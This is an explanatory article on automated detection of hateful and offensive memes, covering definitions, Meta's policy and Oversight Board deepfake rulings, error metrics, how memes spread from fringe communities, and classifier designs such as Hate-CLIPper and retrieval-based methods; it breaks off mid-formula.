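# Hateful and Offensive Memes: Automated Detection, Over-flagging and Bias

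## What is a hateful meme, and what does a classifier do with it?

A hateful meme is a captioned picture that attacks people for their race, religion, sex, disability or a similar characteristic. Users post far more pictures than human moderators could look at, so platforms such as Facebook look for these memes with classifiers, which are programs that sort posts into categories. This is hard because a caption and a picture that are each harmless can be insulting together. In the standard example, the caption "love the way you smell today" becomes an insult when it is put on a photograph of a skunk.

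Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) invented the skunk example for *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, the paper in which researchers at Facebook released an influential set of test memes. They also show two ways to make the meme harmless. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the caption into a compliment. Keeping the skunk but changing the caption to say that skunks have a very particular smell turns the meme into a plain remark about skunks. They call a harmless meme made by such a small change to a hateful one a benign confounder, and their dataset contains many. A program that reads only captions must label the insult and the compliment the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. A program that looks only at pictures has the same problem with the two skunk memes.

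The skunk meme is rude to whoever receives it, but it isn't hate speech because it has nothing to do with anybody's race or religion. Kiela and colleagues call it "mean" and kept it out of the dataset. They used it as an example because they thought it distasteful to display real hate speech so prominently. If the caption were changed to name a religious group, the meme would be hateful, because it would compare people to an animal on account of their faith.

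### Hateful, offensive, harmful

Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in 1976 for ideas that spread from mind to mind somewhat as genes spread through a population, according to *'Toxic' memes* (Martinez Pandiani, Tjong Kim Sang and Ceolin, 2025), a survey of 158 papers. The media scholar Limor Shifman adapted the word to the internet. Her definition, which *Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes* (Sharma, Alam and colleagues, 2022) adopts, covers a group of digital items that share content, form or stance and that many users circulate, imitate and alter. Strictly, a single picture is only one member of a meme, but researchers who build classifiers nearly always use the word for a single picture with its short text. This leaves out context, because a viewer who has seen forty versions of a joke interprets the next one in light of them, while the classifier usually gets only one image.

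"Offensive" is a broader term than "hateful". *Multimodal Meme Dataset (MultiOFF) for Identifying Offensive Content in Image and Text* (Suryawanshi, Chakravarthi and colleagues, 2020) defines offensive content as content intended to upset or embarrass people by being rude or insulting. Its memes come from the 2016 US presidential election, and one of them shames Hillary Clinton's supporters. That meme is offensive but not hateful, because supporting Clinton is not a characteristic that hate speech rules protect.

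"Harmful" is a broader term still. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any meme that could harm a person, an organisation, a community or society at large, and counts defamation and financial damage as harm. It gives the example of a meme that likens American news networks such as ABC and CNN to China, suggesting that the networks censor. The meme could damage the networks' reputation, though it does not involve anyone's ethnicity or religion and the authors do not consider it offensive.

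Researchers disagree about how the hateful, offensive and harmful categories relate. Pramanick and colleagues treat every hateful or offensive meme as harmful, which is consistent with nested categories, but Sharma and colleagues treat hate and offence as separate types of harm. Suryawanshi and colleagues told their annotators to mark racial abuse, homophobic abuse and attacks on minorities as offensive, together with ordinary personal attacks, and to choose "offensive" when they were unsure whether a meme was sarcastic. Their "offensive" category therefore includes much of what Kiela and colleagues call hateful. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues counted twelve overlapping terms across the literature; "abusive" means "offensive" in one paper and "harmful" in another. Accuracy figures for offensive memes and for hateful ones measure different things, so comparing them proves little.

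Kiela and colleagues considered splitting memes into hateful, offensive and normal, but rejected the idea. They thought it would blur the line between hateful and offensive and make the verdict harder to act on. *AHA-Memes* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 5,000 hand-labelled Arabic memes, still follows this approach, and labels rude or insulting memes "not hateful" whenever no protected group is the target. A savage insult to a politician therefore gets the same label as a harmless meme. Annotators also have to make difficult decisions about where insult ends and hate begins. *AHA-Memes* labels as hateful a doctored portrait that mocks a woman's appearance, which a different annotator could easily have called a personal insult.

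### Whose definition?

Most of this work relies on the definition Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2020. They count a meme as hateful if it attacks people, openly or by implication, for their race, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, caste, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, illness or disability. An attack can be violent or dehumanising speech, a claim that the group is inferior, or a call to exclude or segregate it. They also count memes that mock a hate crime as hateful.

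There are two exceptions. A meme may attack an individual if the attack is not based on one of the listed characteristics, so it may mock a president's tax plan but not his disability. A meme may also attack a group that itself perpetrates hate, such as a terrorist organisation, but equating that organisation with an ethnic group is still hateful. To apply the second exception, a classifier needs to know which organisations are terrorist ones and whether the meme is about the organisation or about everyone who shares its members' background, and neither fact is written in the meme itself.

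This definition resembled Facebook's own rules at the time. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, replaced its hate speech policy with one on "hateful conduct". The list of protected characteristics in Meta's *Hateful conduct* is still close to the 2020 list, and the policy still covers dehumanising comparisons, slurs and calls for exclusion. In places it is more specific than the research definition, explicitly banning Blackface, Holocaust denial and the claim that Jews control finance or the media. But Meta also removed a good deal, including the explicit bans on describing women as household objects, calling transgender people "it", and declaring that one hates or despises a group.

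Meta's current policy allows some memes that the 2020 definition counts as hateful. A meme that calls gay people mentally ill is hateful by the 2020 definition because it claims inferiority based on sexual orientation. Meta now expressly allows claims of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. A meme that calls immigrants stupid is also hateful by the 2020 definition, which covers immigration status. Meta protects immigrants and refugees only from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons with vermin, and puts insults to intelligence in a less severe tier. A classifier trained on the 2020 labels would flag both memes, and both flags would be mistakes under Facebook's current rules.

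Meta's policy also has exceptions that the research definition lacks. Users may repeat a slur or someone else's hateful words to condemn or report them. They may also use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way. Meta sometimes allows satire that mocks the hateful element or the people who hold such views. The speaker's intention must be clear, and Meta reserves the right to remove the post if it isn't. This rule is hard for a classifier to apply because it depends on what the poster intended, and the classifier may have only the meme.

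Even people with the full case file disagree about how the policy applies. In September 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, ruled on a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appears to welcome refugees even if they commit rape (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). Meta had left the video up because it took the accusation to cover only some refugees. The majority of the Board read it as an accusation against refugees as a whole and ordered its removal, while a minority thought the target was the politician's supposed opinions. The outcome depended on whether an unqualified plural noun meant "all" or "some", and the same rule governs memes.

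### From a score to a decision

A classifier of the traditional kind returns a score, a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the meme looks more like the hateful examples in its training data. The simplest version, which Suryawanshi and colleagues used as a baseline on captions alone, is logistic regression. The program counts how often each word occurs, multiplies each count $x_i$ by a weight $\beta_i$ learned from labelled examples, and adds up the results. The sum is the logarithm of the odds:

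$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

Here $p$ is the score. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and with natural logarithms a sum of 1.4 gives about 0.8. Classifiers that read picture and text together replace the word counts with much richer measurements, but they commonly produce a single number too. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the meme is hateful only if somebody has checked the scores against outcomes.

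Someone has to pick a threshold, and the system flags any meme that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts.

Newer systems often answer in words instead of producing a number. They use a vision-language model, a large model that accepts images and text and answers in text, so an engineer can ask it whether a meme is hateful. The prompt in *Yuvion VL* (2026), which presents a model for content safety, includes the picture, the caption and a definition of a hateful meme, and tells the model to answer only "hateful" or "non-hateful". The definition requires the attack to come from the combination of image and text. Read literally, it excludes a meme whose caption is hateful on its own, which Kiela and colleagues include. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) give no definition in their basic prompt and ask for a label with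 a brief reason, so the label depends on how the model interprets "hateful".

If a model answers in one word, an engineer has no threshold to adjust unless they can read the probability the model assigned to that word. The reasons a model gives are still useful. Chowdhury and colleagues tested four small, now old models. One of them, GPT-4o mini, correctly labelled a racist meme about Black children as hateful, but in its explanation it mistook the stock phrase of a familiar joke format for the insult and overlooked the actual insult, a line about a shooting range. All four models judged a meme mocking a child with cancer to be a harmless joke.

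### Counting the mistakes

The classifier and human annotators each label every meme as hateful or not, which puts it in one of four cells. Suppose a classifier labels 100 memes, 10 of which are hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 (false positives) | 81 (true negatives) | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

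The false negative rate is the share of hateful memes that the classifier misses, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless memes that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged memes that are hateful, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless meme in ten, but it still produces more false alarms than correct flags because harmless memes outnumber hateful ones nine to one.

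Precision therefore depends heavily on the proportion of memes that are hateful. With the same two error rates, precision would be 89% on the test set of Kiela and colleagues, where half of the memes are hateful, but below 8% if one meme in a hundred were hateful. The real proportion on a platform is likely to be low. Kmainasi and colleagues used a model to select likely hateful memes for human labelling, which is why 37% of their hand-labelled memes were hateful. Hate was relatively rare among the roughly 66,000 remaining memes, which another model labelled.

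Accuracy, the share of all memes that the classifier gets right, is 89% in the table. A program that never flags anything would score 90%. Macro-F1 is a guard against this. The F1 score of a class combines precision with recall, the share of that class the classifier finds, and it is low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

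For the hateful class in the table, precision is 0.47, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.59. For the harmless class, F1 is 0.94. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.76. The program that never flags anything gets an F1 of 0 for the hateful class and 0.95 for the harmless class, so its macro-F1 is 0.47 and never flagging no longer produces a high score. Kmainasi and colleagues use macro-F1 as their main measure.

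Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 100 memes make 900 pairs of one hateful and one harmless meme; if the hateful one scores higher in 810 of them, AUROC is 0.90. The table is not enough to calculate AUROC, because it records only which side of the threshold each meme fell on. The 8 flagged hateful memes all score higher than the 81 unflagged harmless ones, and the 2 missed ones score lower than the 9 false positives, but the order within the other pairs is unknown, so AUROC could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98. A good AUROC also does not determine how many harmless posts a platform will flag at its chosen threshold.

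These figures are averages over all memes, so they can hide over-flagging, in which wrongful flags fall on some groups more than others. Suppose 15 of the 90 harmless memes name a minority, and 6 of the 9 false positives are among those 15. The false positive rate is then 40% for memes that name the minority and 4% for the rest, while the overall rate is still 10%.

Such a gap arises easily because the words and faces in attacks on a group also appear in the group's own speech. "Muslim" occurs in memes that insult Muslims, in Muslims' jokes about their own families and in their complaints about the insults. A classifier that relies heavily on the word will flag all three, and one that ignores it can fail to identify whom a hateful meme attacks.

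## How are memes used to spread hate, and what has AI image generation changed?

The same ambiguity that confuses classifiers helps people spread hate, because they can post an attack that outsiders take for a harmless joke. If somebody complains about a racist caption under a cartoon, the poster can reply that it was only meant to be funny, and a moderator can only guess what the poster intended.

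Memes are also easy to vary. A new caption or pasted-in figure can give a new message to a template, the picture or layout that versions of a meme share. The cartoon character Pepe the Frog looks smug or sad in many memes that attack nobody, but the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, treats him as a hate symbol. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) shows versions in which the frog wears a Nazi officer's cap in front of the gates of Auschwitz. In another version, two frogs drawn as the velociraptors from *Jurassic Park* hunt for the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature of a greedy Jew. A classifier that treats every Pepe as hateful will also flag the many memes that use him harmlessly.

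Some memes make sense only to insiders. "Remove Kebab", which was among the most posted memes on the social network Gab in 2016 and 2017, sounds like a remark about food unless the viewer knows that "kebab" stands for Muslims. *Evolver* (2024) presents a detection method that tries to supply such background, based on the idea that new memes arise when people fuse older memes and cultural references. For each new meme, the system looks up several older ones that it probably descends from, and a vision-language model summarises what they have in common, including anything hateful. The system then adds this summary to the prompt for judging whether the new meme is hateful. The method can't help much with newly invented codes because it needs a collection that already contains the relevant older memes.

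### From fringe boards to large platforms

Zannettou and colleagues measured how memes travel between online communities. They collected 160 million images from 2.6 billion posts made between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, Gab and /pol/. /pol/ is the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous image forum with very little moderation. Gab attracted users whom other platforms had banned. The researchers treated The_Donald, a section of Reddit for supporters of Donald Trump, as a separate community.

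To recognise versions of the same meme, they computed a perceptual hash of each image, a fingerprint of 64 binary digits that small edits change only slightly. They grouped images from /pol/, Gab and The_Donald whose fingerprints differed in at most 8 digits, and named the groups by comparing them with the galleries of Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes. This produced about 12,600 named groups. Three of the researchers checked 200 of them and judged 89% of the names correct. The team then searched all the communities for images that matched a named group.

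Racist memes were far more common on the fringe sites. Users of /pol/ posted the Happy Merchant 49,608 times in 13 months, which was 3.8% of all the meme posts that the researchers matched there. The whole of Reddit had only about 3,900 posts with racist memes, of which 359 (9.3%) were on The_Donald. The two most popular memes on Twitter, Roll Safe and Evil Kermit, were harmless. Racist memes also scored lower in user votes, averaging 95 on Reddit, against 142 for other memes, and 36 on Gab, against 85.

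These counts leave out a good deal of hate. The researchers called a meme racist only if Know Your Meme had tagged it "racism", "racist" or "antisemitism", which gave them 117 memes. Because the tags apply to a meme's template, they miss hate in particular versions, where it often appears. Pepe the Frog and "Remove Kebab" did not qualify, so an image of Pepe in Nazi uniform counted as non-racist.

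The researchers also wanted to know which community a meme had come from. They could not see where a user had found a picture, so they estimated it from the timing of posts with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate at which a meme appears in community $k$ at time $t$ is:

$$\lambda_k(t) = \mu_k + \sum_{t_i < t} W_{c_i k}\, g_{c_i k}(t - t_i)$$

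Here $\mu_k$ is the background rate, at which the meme would appear without influence from earlier posts in the study. Each earlier post $i$, made at time $t_i$ in community $c_i$, temporarily raises the rate. The weight $W$ is the average number of further posts that such a post causes in community $k$, and $g$ describes when those posts appear, usually soon after the original. A weight of 1.2 from Twitter to Reddit means that each Twitter post causes an average of 1.2 more posts on Reddit.

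When a new post appears, the model divides responsibility for it in proportion to the terms of the sum. If the background contributes 1 and an earlier post on /pol/ contributes 3, /pol/ gets 75% of the responsibility. The researchers followed these chains back to their start, so /pol/ also gets credit for a meme that started there and reached Reddit through Twitter.

By this estimate, /pol/ caused about 6% of the racist meme posts on the rest of Reddit and 4% of those on Twitter, compared with about 4% and 3% for other memes. Its influence was larger on the fringe communities, where it caused 19% of the racist meme posts on Gab and 15% of those on The_Donald. No other outside community caused as many racist meme posts on any of these sites, but the model traced 89% of those on Reddit and 93% of those on Twitter to the platform itself rather than to the fringe communities in the study. Those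 shares include memes that users brought in from places the researchers did not track, such as Facebook.

The_Donald was much better than /pol/ at getting its memes reposted elsewhere. For every 100 racist memes on The_Donald, about 23 posts followed in other communities, compared with about 1 for every 100 on /pol/. Zannettou and colleagues attribute the low figure for /pol/ to natural selection, in which its users produce an enormous number of memes and only the best ones spread elsewhere. The model does not test this because it doesn't measure meme quality. A simpler explanation for part of the difference in racist memes is that just over half of those 23 posts appeared elsewhere on Reddit, where members of The_Donald already had accounts.

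The study probably exaggerates the role of fringe communities in meme culture as a whole, because the researchers built their groups only from fringe images. A meme that spread on Twitter without reaching /pol/, Gab or The_Donald is missing from the data. The communities have also changed since 2017 (Reddit closed The_Donald in 2020, for example), so the percentages don't describe today's internet.

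The researchers suggested that platforms could use their image fingerprints to find hateful variants automatically. Matching is fast enough that two graphics processors compared 73 images a second with all the named groups. But a fingerprint records what a picture looks like, and many different jokes share one picture. One group of images based on the Conspiracy Keanu meme matched 126 entries in Know Your Meme, mostly other memes that put text on a related image. A platform that blocked everything resembling one hateful version could easily remove harmless versions with a different caption.

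### What generators add

Users of /pol/ made 124 distinct groups of Happy Merchant images before modern image generators existed, so people could already produce hateful memes in bulk without AI. Zannettou and colleagues describe an early attempt to automate meme-making, a Twitter bot that combined news headlines with familiar meme pictures. People easily recognised its output as memes, but the memes weren't funny.

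With an AI image generator, people can make memes without starting from an existing picture. This weakens fingerprint matching, which works because users copy and lightly edit the same images. Someone who generates a new picture for each post can repeat the same hateful idea without producing a near-copy of anything in the platform's records, so the platform has to rely on a classifier that can detect the idea. Generators also make it easy to produce realistic footage of a particular person, and viewers may believe that person really said or did what the footage shows.

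People who make hateful memes could also misuse detectors. Researchers warned in 2019 that someone could use a detector to rank combinations of pictures and text by how hateful they are. This is a reason to be careful about who gets unlimited access to a detector's scores, but outside researchers need some access to find out whether it over-flags minorities.

### Two fake videos on Facebook

On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on two AI-generated videos that Meta had left on Facebook. One was the fake of the Scottish councillor, and the other mocked a young Muslim woman in Europe. Meta's rules on hate and harassment apply to videos as well as captioned pictures.

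The young woman had spoken to a news outlet as a volunteer for a group that campaigns for better health education, particularly about menstruation, for women and girls from ethnic minorities. Somebody then manipulated the footage. In the altered video, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), she introduces herself as the holder of a new official health role for her country, promises to show how to stay in shape, exercises at a gym and gives diet advice while eating junk food. She said none of this in the real interview. Kitson's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (2026) reports that the video was one of a series of fakes about her, some of which had tens of millions of views.

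Meta decided that the video, which someone had faked from a woman's interview, did not break its rules on bullying and harassment. Those rules protect private adults from statements that their physical appearance is inferior and from "unwanted manipulated imagery". Meta found no such statement in the video, and it said the rule on manipulated imagery does not cover false depictions of how someone behaved.

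The Board disagreed, found that the video violated the bullying and harassment policy, and ordered Meta to remove it. It also recommended that Meta extend its definition of unwanted manipulated imagery to deepfakes that show private individuals saying or doing things they never said or did, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). Meta promised to comply within seven days and, where technically possible, to act against identical content in the same context. That promise does not clearly cover the rest of the series, or a new fake that makes the same joke with different footage.

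The Board treated the case as harassment, and a classifier for hateful memes might well not have flagged the video. As Meta describes it, the video does not mention the woman's religion or ethnicity. It ridicules her as an individual, which the usual research definition does not count as hateful unless the attack is based on a protected characteristic. A viewer who knows that she campaigns for minority women may see the ridicule differently, but that knowledge comes from outside the video. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that Pamela San Martin, a co-chair of the Board, said people increasingly use deepfakes to harass women and silence them in public debate.

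The councillor's case did concern hate speech, because the words falsely attributed to her accuse refugees of rape. In November 2025 a user posted the video in an album with a photograph of several named women, including the councillor, at a protest against the far right. The album's caption accused her of tax evasion without giving evidence, according to Meta's page on the Oversight Board case. The councillor and another user reported the video, but Meta's systems did not send the reports to a human reviewer. Both users appealed, and again no human reviewed the post. The other user took the case to the Board, and Meta concluded that the video could stay up without an AI label.

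Bot Mutiny reports that Meta read the video as satire that reversed the politician's public position. The same excuse makes memes useful for spreading hate. Meta also thought a "high risk" AI label unnecessary because no election or crisis was near and few people had engaged with the post. The album and video had more than 5,000 views, and the majority of the Board found the argument about timing and reach unconvincing. The councillor told the Board that the invented words contradicted everything she stood for, and that she had tried several times to have the video removed, including by going to the police.

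The Oversight Board's majority ordered the video removed under the hate speech rules. If misinformation had been the only issue, the majority would have left the video up but required a "high risk" label. Some members wanted a milder label, while others thought the harm serious enough to justify removal as misinformation, partly because Meta rarely applies AI labels in practice, according to the Board.

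The Board called Meta's protections against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". It asked Meta to use high-risk labels more widely, rank labelled posts lower in feeds and impose heavier penalties on accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content. According to Kitson, it also asked for a warning screen before certain AI-generated posts. Meta had 60 days to respond.

Neither ruling shows how common such videos are, because the Board selects only a small share of the cases that users appeal. The councillor's case shows why labels are a limited remedy for AI-generated hate. From a label, viewers could learn that she never spoke those words, but they would still hear the accusation against refugees.

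## How does a model read picture and text together?

Most classifiers for hateful memes extract the caption, turn the picture and the caption into lists of numbers, combine the lists and calculate a score. Combining the lists is the hard part, and the main designs differ mostly in how they do it.

### Turning a meme into numbers

A platform receives the skunk meme captioned "love the way you smell today" as a single image file, so an optical character recognition (OCR) program first has to find the letters and convert them into text. Its mistakes carry through to the classifier. If the program reads "smell" as "small", the insult is lost. Scores on the Hateful Memes dataset often don't reflect these errors, because Kiela and colleagues rebuilt every meme with a tool that recorded the caption, and classifiers can use that clean text.

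An image encoder then processes the picture. An encoder is a neural network that turns its input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. One widely used image encoder shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, cuts it into 256 small squares and describes each square with numbers. Many layers of calculation then combine information from different squares, so that black fur, a white stripe and a bushy tail together produce an embedding typical of skunks. No single number in the list stands for "skunk". Together, the numbers give the picture a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where pictures with similar content are near each other.

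A text encoder does the same for the caption. It splits the caption into words and parts of words, looks up numbers for each, and mixes them, so "smell" gets different numbers in "love the way you smell today" than in "skunks have a very particular smell".

Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

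### Why adding two scores can fail

The simplest way to combine picture and text is late fusion, in which one model scores the picture, another scores the caption, and the program averages the two scores. When Kiela and colleagues tried this, accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 62.8% using only the caption, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

Late fusion has a mathematical limit that appears when the picture can reverse the caption's meaning. Suppose picture $I_1$ shows a skunk and picture $I_2$ shows roses. Caption $T_1$ tells members of a religious group that they smell just like this, and caption $T_2$ tells them they smell nothing like this. The skunk with $T_1$ is hateful, and so are the roses with $T_2$. Swapping the captions makes both memes harmless.

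Late fusion gives each meme a score of the form $a(\text{image}) + b(\text{text})$. The scores of the two hateful memes add up to

$$[a(I_1) + b(T_1)] + [a(I_2) + b(T_2)]$$

and the scores of the two harmless memes add up to

$$[a(I_1) + b(T_2)] + [a(I_2) + b(T_1)].$$

Both totals contain the same four numbers, so they are equal. If some threshold $t$ separated the memes, both hateful scores would be above $t$ and their total above $2t$, while the harmless total would be at most $2t$. The totals are equal, so no such threshold exists. Better scoring models or different weights for picture and text don't help, because each meme's score is still one number for the picture plus one for the text.

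The proof needs both hateful memes. If only the skunk with $T_1$ were hateful, the program could give one point for the skunk, one for $T_1$ and none for the roses or $T_2$. The hateful meme would score 2 and the others 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 1.5 would separate it from them. The original skunk meme and its two benign confounders follow this easier pattern, so the proof explains only part of the poor result for late fusion. Giving points for a skunk also likely helps little on new memes, because most pictures of skunks have nothing to do with hate.

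Multiplying two variables, $x$ and $y$, solves the harder case. Let $x$ be 1 if the pictured thing smells bad and −1 if it smells good. Let $y$ be 1 if the caption likens people to the picture and −1 if it denies the likeness.

| Picture | Caption | Label | $x$ | $y$ | $x+y$ | $xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk | Just like this | Hateful | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Roses | Nothing like this | Hateful | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
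| Skunk | Nothing like this | Harmless | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Roses | Just like this | Harmless | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The sums for the harmless memes fall between those for the two hateful ones, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two groups. The product is 1 for both hateful memes and −1 for both harmless ones, so a threshold of 0 separates them.

Engineers can join the two embeddings end to end (concatenation) and feed them to a neural network with at least one hidden layer, an intermediate step between the input and the score. Such a network can learn to behave as if it multiplied, so engineers don't have to program the multiplication. Logistic regression on the joined embeddings can't learn this because it only adds up weighted numbers.

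### Joint transformers

VisualBERT combines picture and text much earlier. An object detector picks out regions of the picture, such as the skunk and the grass, and describes each with numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then processes the regions and the words of the caption as one sequence.

The transformer relates words and picture regions through a calculation called attention. For each word, it multiplies the word's numbers by those of every other word and region to measure how closely they are related, then mixes in information from the closest matches. The word "smell" can therefore take in information from the skunk region long before the model computes its final score. Because attention multiplies picture features by text features, the limit on adding scores doesn't apply.

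*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020) combines several VisualBERT models. This system came third among 3,173 participants in Facebook's Hateful Memes competition, with an AUROC of 0.811. The winner reached about 0.845 by combining several kinds of model and adding outside information, including the race and gender that other software assigned to people in the pictures.

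The object detector makes these models slow. Kumar and Nandakumar (2022), in *Hate-CLIPper*, also object that early combination suits captions that describe a picture, but a meme's caption often says something quite different. Kiela and colleagues' results fit this objection. Pretraining VisualBERT on ordinary captioned photographs raised its AUROC on memes only from 0.744 to 0.754, about as much as the scores varied between runs.

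### Multiplying CLIP features

Kumar and Nandakumar start instead from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying texts. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts. A photograph of a skunk and the word "skunk" therefore end up with similar embeddings, which makes multiplying picture features by text features more useful.

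Their classifier, Hate-CLIPper, leaves the CLIP encoders unchanged and adds a small trainable layer after each one to adapt the embeddings to memes. This produces a list $p$ for the picture and a list $t$ for the caption, each with 1,024 numbers. The classifier then multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other:

$$R = p \otimes t, \qquad R_{jk} = p_j t_k$$

The result is a matrix of about a million products, which a small neural network turns into a score. One product might combine a picture feature for a bad smell with a caption feature for the word "you", although real features rarely have such clear meanings.

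A network that uses the whole matrix has 1.1 billion adjustable numbers. Kumar and Nandakumar also tried a version with 5 million, which keeps only the diagonal, the 1,024 products $p_j t_j$. It reached an AUROC of 0.858, slightly better than the full matrix's best result of 0.851.

Explicit multiplication helped less than the proof might suggest. Concatenating the same CLIP features gave an AUROC of 0.799 with one hidden layer and 0.838 with five, so a deeper network learned most of what was needed. The choice of encoders mattered far more. AUROC fell below 0.59 when the researchers replaced CLIP with picture and text encoders developed separately, and below 0.63 when they let training on the memes alter CLIP. *MemeCLIP* (2024) deals with the small size of meme datasets by adding light adapter layers to CLIP, with connections that carry the original features past them.

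Hate-CLIPper depends on CLIP, which is a weakness in languages that are rare in CLIP's training data. On Tamil memes with captions in Latin letters, multiplying picture and text features worked no better than concatenating them. Kumar and Nandakumar suspect that CLIP wasn't trained on such text, so the two sets of features didn't match.

The matrix gives only a rough idea of why a meme received its score. Kumar and Nandakumar grouped hateful memes by the products that contributed most to their classification as hateful. The memes in one group mostly referred to death, in either the picture or the caption, but other groups had no clear theme.

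### Looking up similar memes

Even with CLIP features, a model can have trouble telling a hateful meme from a benign confounder, a harmless meme that shares its picture or caption, because the two get similar embeddings. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Hate-CLIPper scored a hateful meme at only 0.038. The meme's cosine similarity to its two benign confounders was 0.90 and 0.91.

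They retrained the upper layers of the classifier to pull such memes apart. For each training meme, the program finds a very similar meme with the same label and a very similar one with the opposite label. It also takes other memes with the opposite label from the current batch. It then minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum e^{s^-}}$$

where $s^+$ is the similarity to the meme with the same label and each $s^-$ is the similarity to a meme with the opposite label. With a single opposite meme, similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 give a loss of 0.74. If training pushes the opposite meme away to −0.9, the loss falls to 0.17. After this training, the hateful meme in the example scored close to 1, and its similarity to both confounders was below −0.7.

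AUROC on the Hateful Memes dataset rose from 0.855 to 0.870. On 24 confounder memes that the researchers picked by hand, accuracy rose from 67% to 83%. That is a gain of only four memes, so it is weak evidence on its own.

The new embeddings also allow classification by vote. The program looks up the labelled memes most similar to a new one and calculates

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\sum_k \bar{y}_k s_k\right)$$

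where $s_k$ is the similarity of stored meme $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is 1 if that meme is hateful and −1 if it is harmless. The function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Two hateful neighbours with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a harmless one with 0.8 give a sum of 0.8 and a score of 0.69.

When a new kind of hateful meme appears, moderators can add labelled examples to the collection the model searches, without retraining the model. This helps, but less than training does. Mei and colleagues trained a model on Pramanick and colleagues' COVID-19 memes and tested it on Hateful Memes. Its AUROC was 0.600 when it looked up COVID-19 memes and 0.666 when it looked up labelled Hateful Memes. A model that had also trained on Hateful Memes reached 0.867.

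*Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to vision-language models. Its system, now called RA-HMD, first adapts the model to the task and then trains only the layers on top to separate similar memes with opposite labels. It reached an AUROC of 0.911 on Hateful Memes. After training on COVID-19 memes alone, it classified 69.3% of Hateful Memes correctly by vote, compared with 55.4% for its ordinary trained classifier. Only the vote had access to labelled examples from Hateful Memes, so the gap reflects the value of fresh labels at least as much as that of voting.

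RA-HMD's developers found no consistent benefit from putting a few labelled examples in a model's prompt. In one case that Chowdhury and colleagues describe, the old model LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a Holocaust joke with a photograph of Nazi soldiers when it was given no examples. With three example memes in the prompt, it called the joke harmless and described the photograph as people "possibly from a past era".

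Retrieval copies the labels of similar memes, so if annotators wrongly marked a community's own jokes as hateful, it will mislabel similar jokes too. A platform can keep separate collections for different cultures, as Mei and colleagues suggest, but people still have to label them accurately.

### Explaining before deciding

Vision-language models can explain a meme before labelling it, which gives a moderator more to check than a score does, but explaining first has often made the labels worse. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after training it on labelled memes. On MAMI, a dataset of misogynous memes, its macro-F1 was 0.781 when it answered directly and 0.728 when it explained first. The explanations often named the wrong target or the wrong kind of attack.

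The researchers modelled their remedy, ExPO-HM, on the training of human moderators. In the first stage, each prompt contains a meme and a policy manual that describes the possible targets and kinds of attack. The model learns to output the right category, such as mockery or dehumanisation.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several explanations and answers for the same meme, and a program rewards each one for using the required format and for being correct. The program then compares each reward $r_g$ with the rest of the group:

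$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of four answers are correct and all four have the right format, the correct ones get a value of 1 and the wrong ones get −1. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. The model trains only on detailed categories for the first half of this stage. After that, half of the examples require only a verdict of hateful or harmless.

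An extra reward depends on how certain the model is of its label after writing the explanation. For a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$ for "yes", the uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

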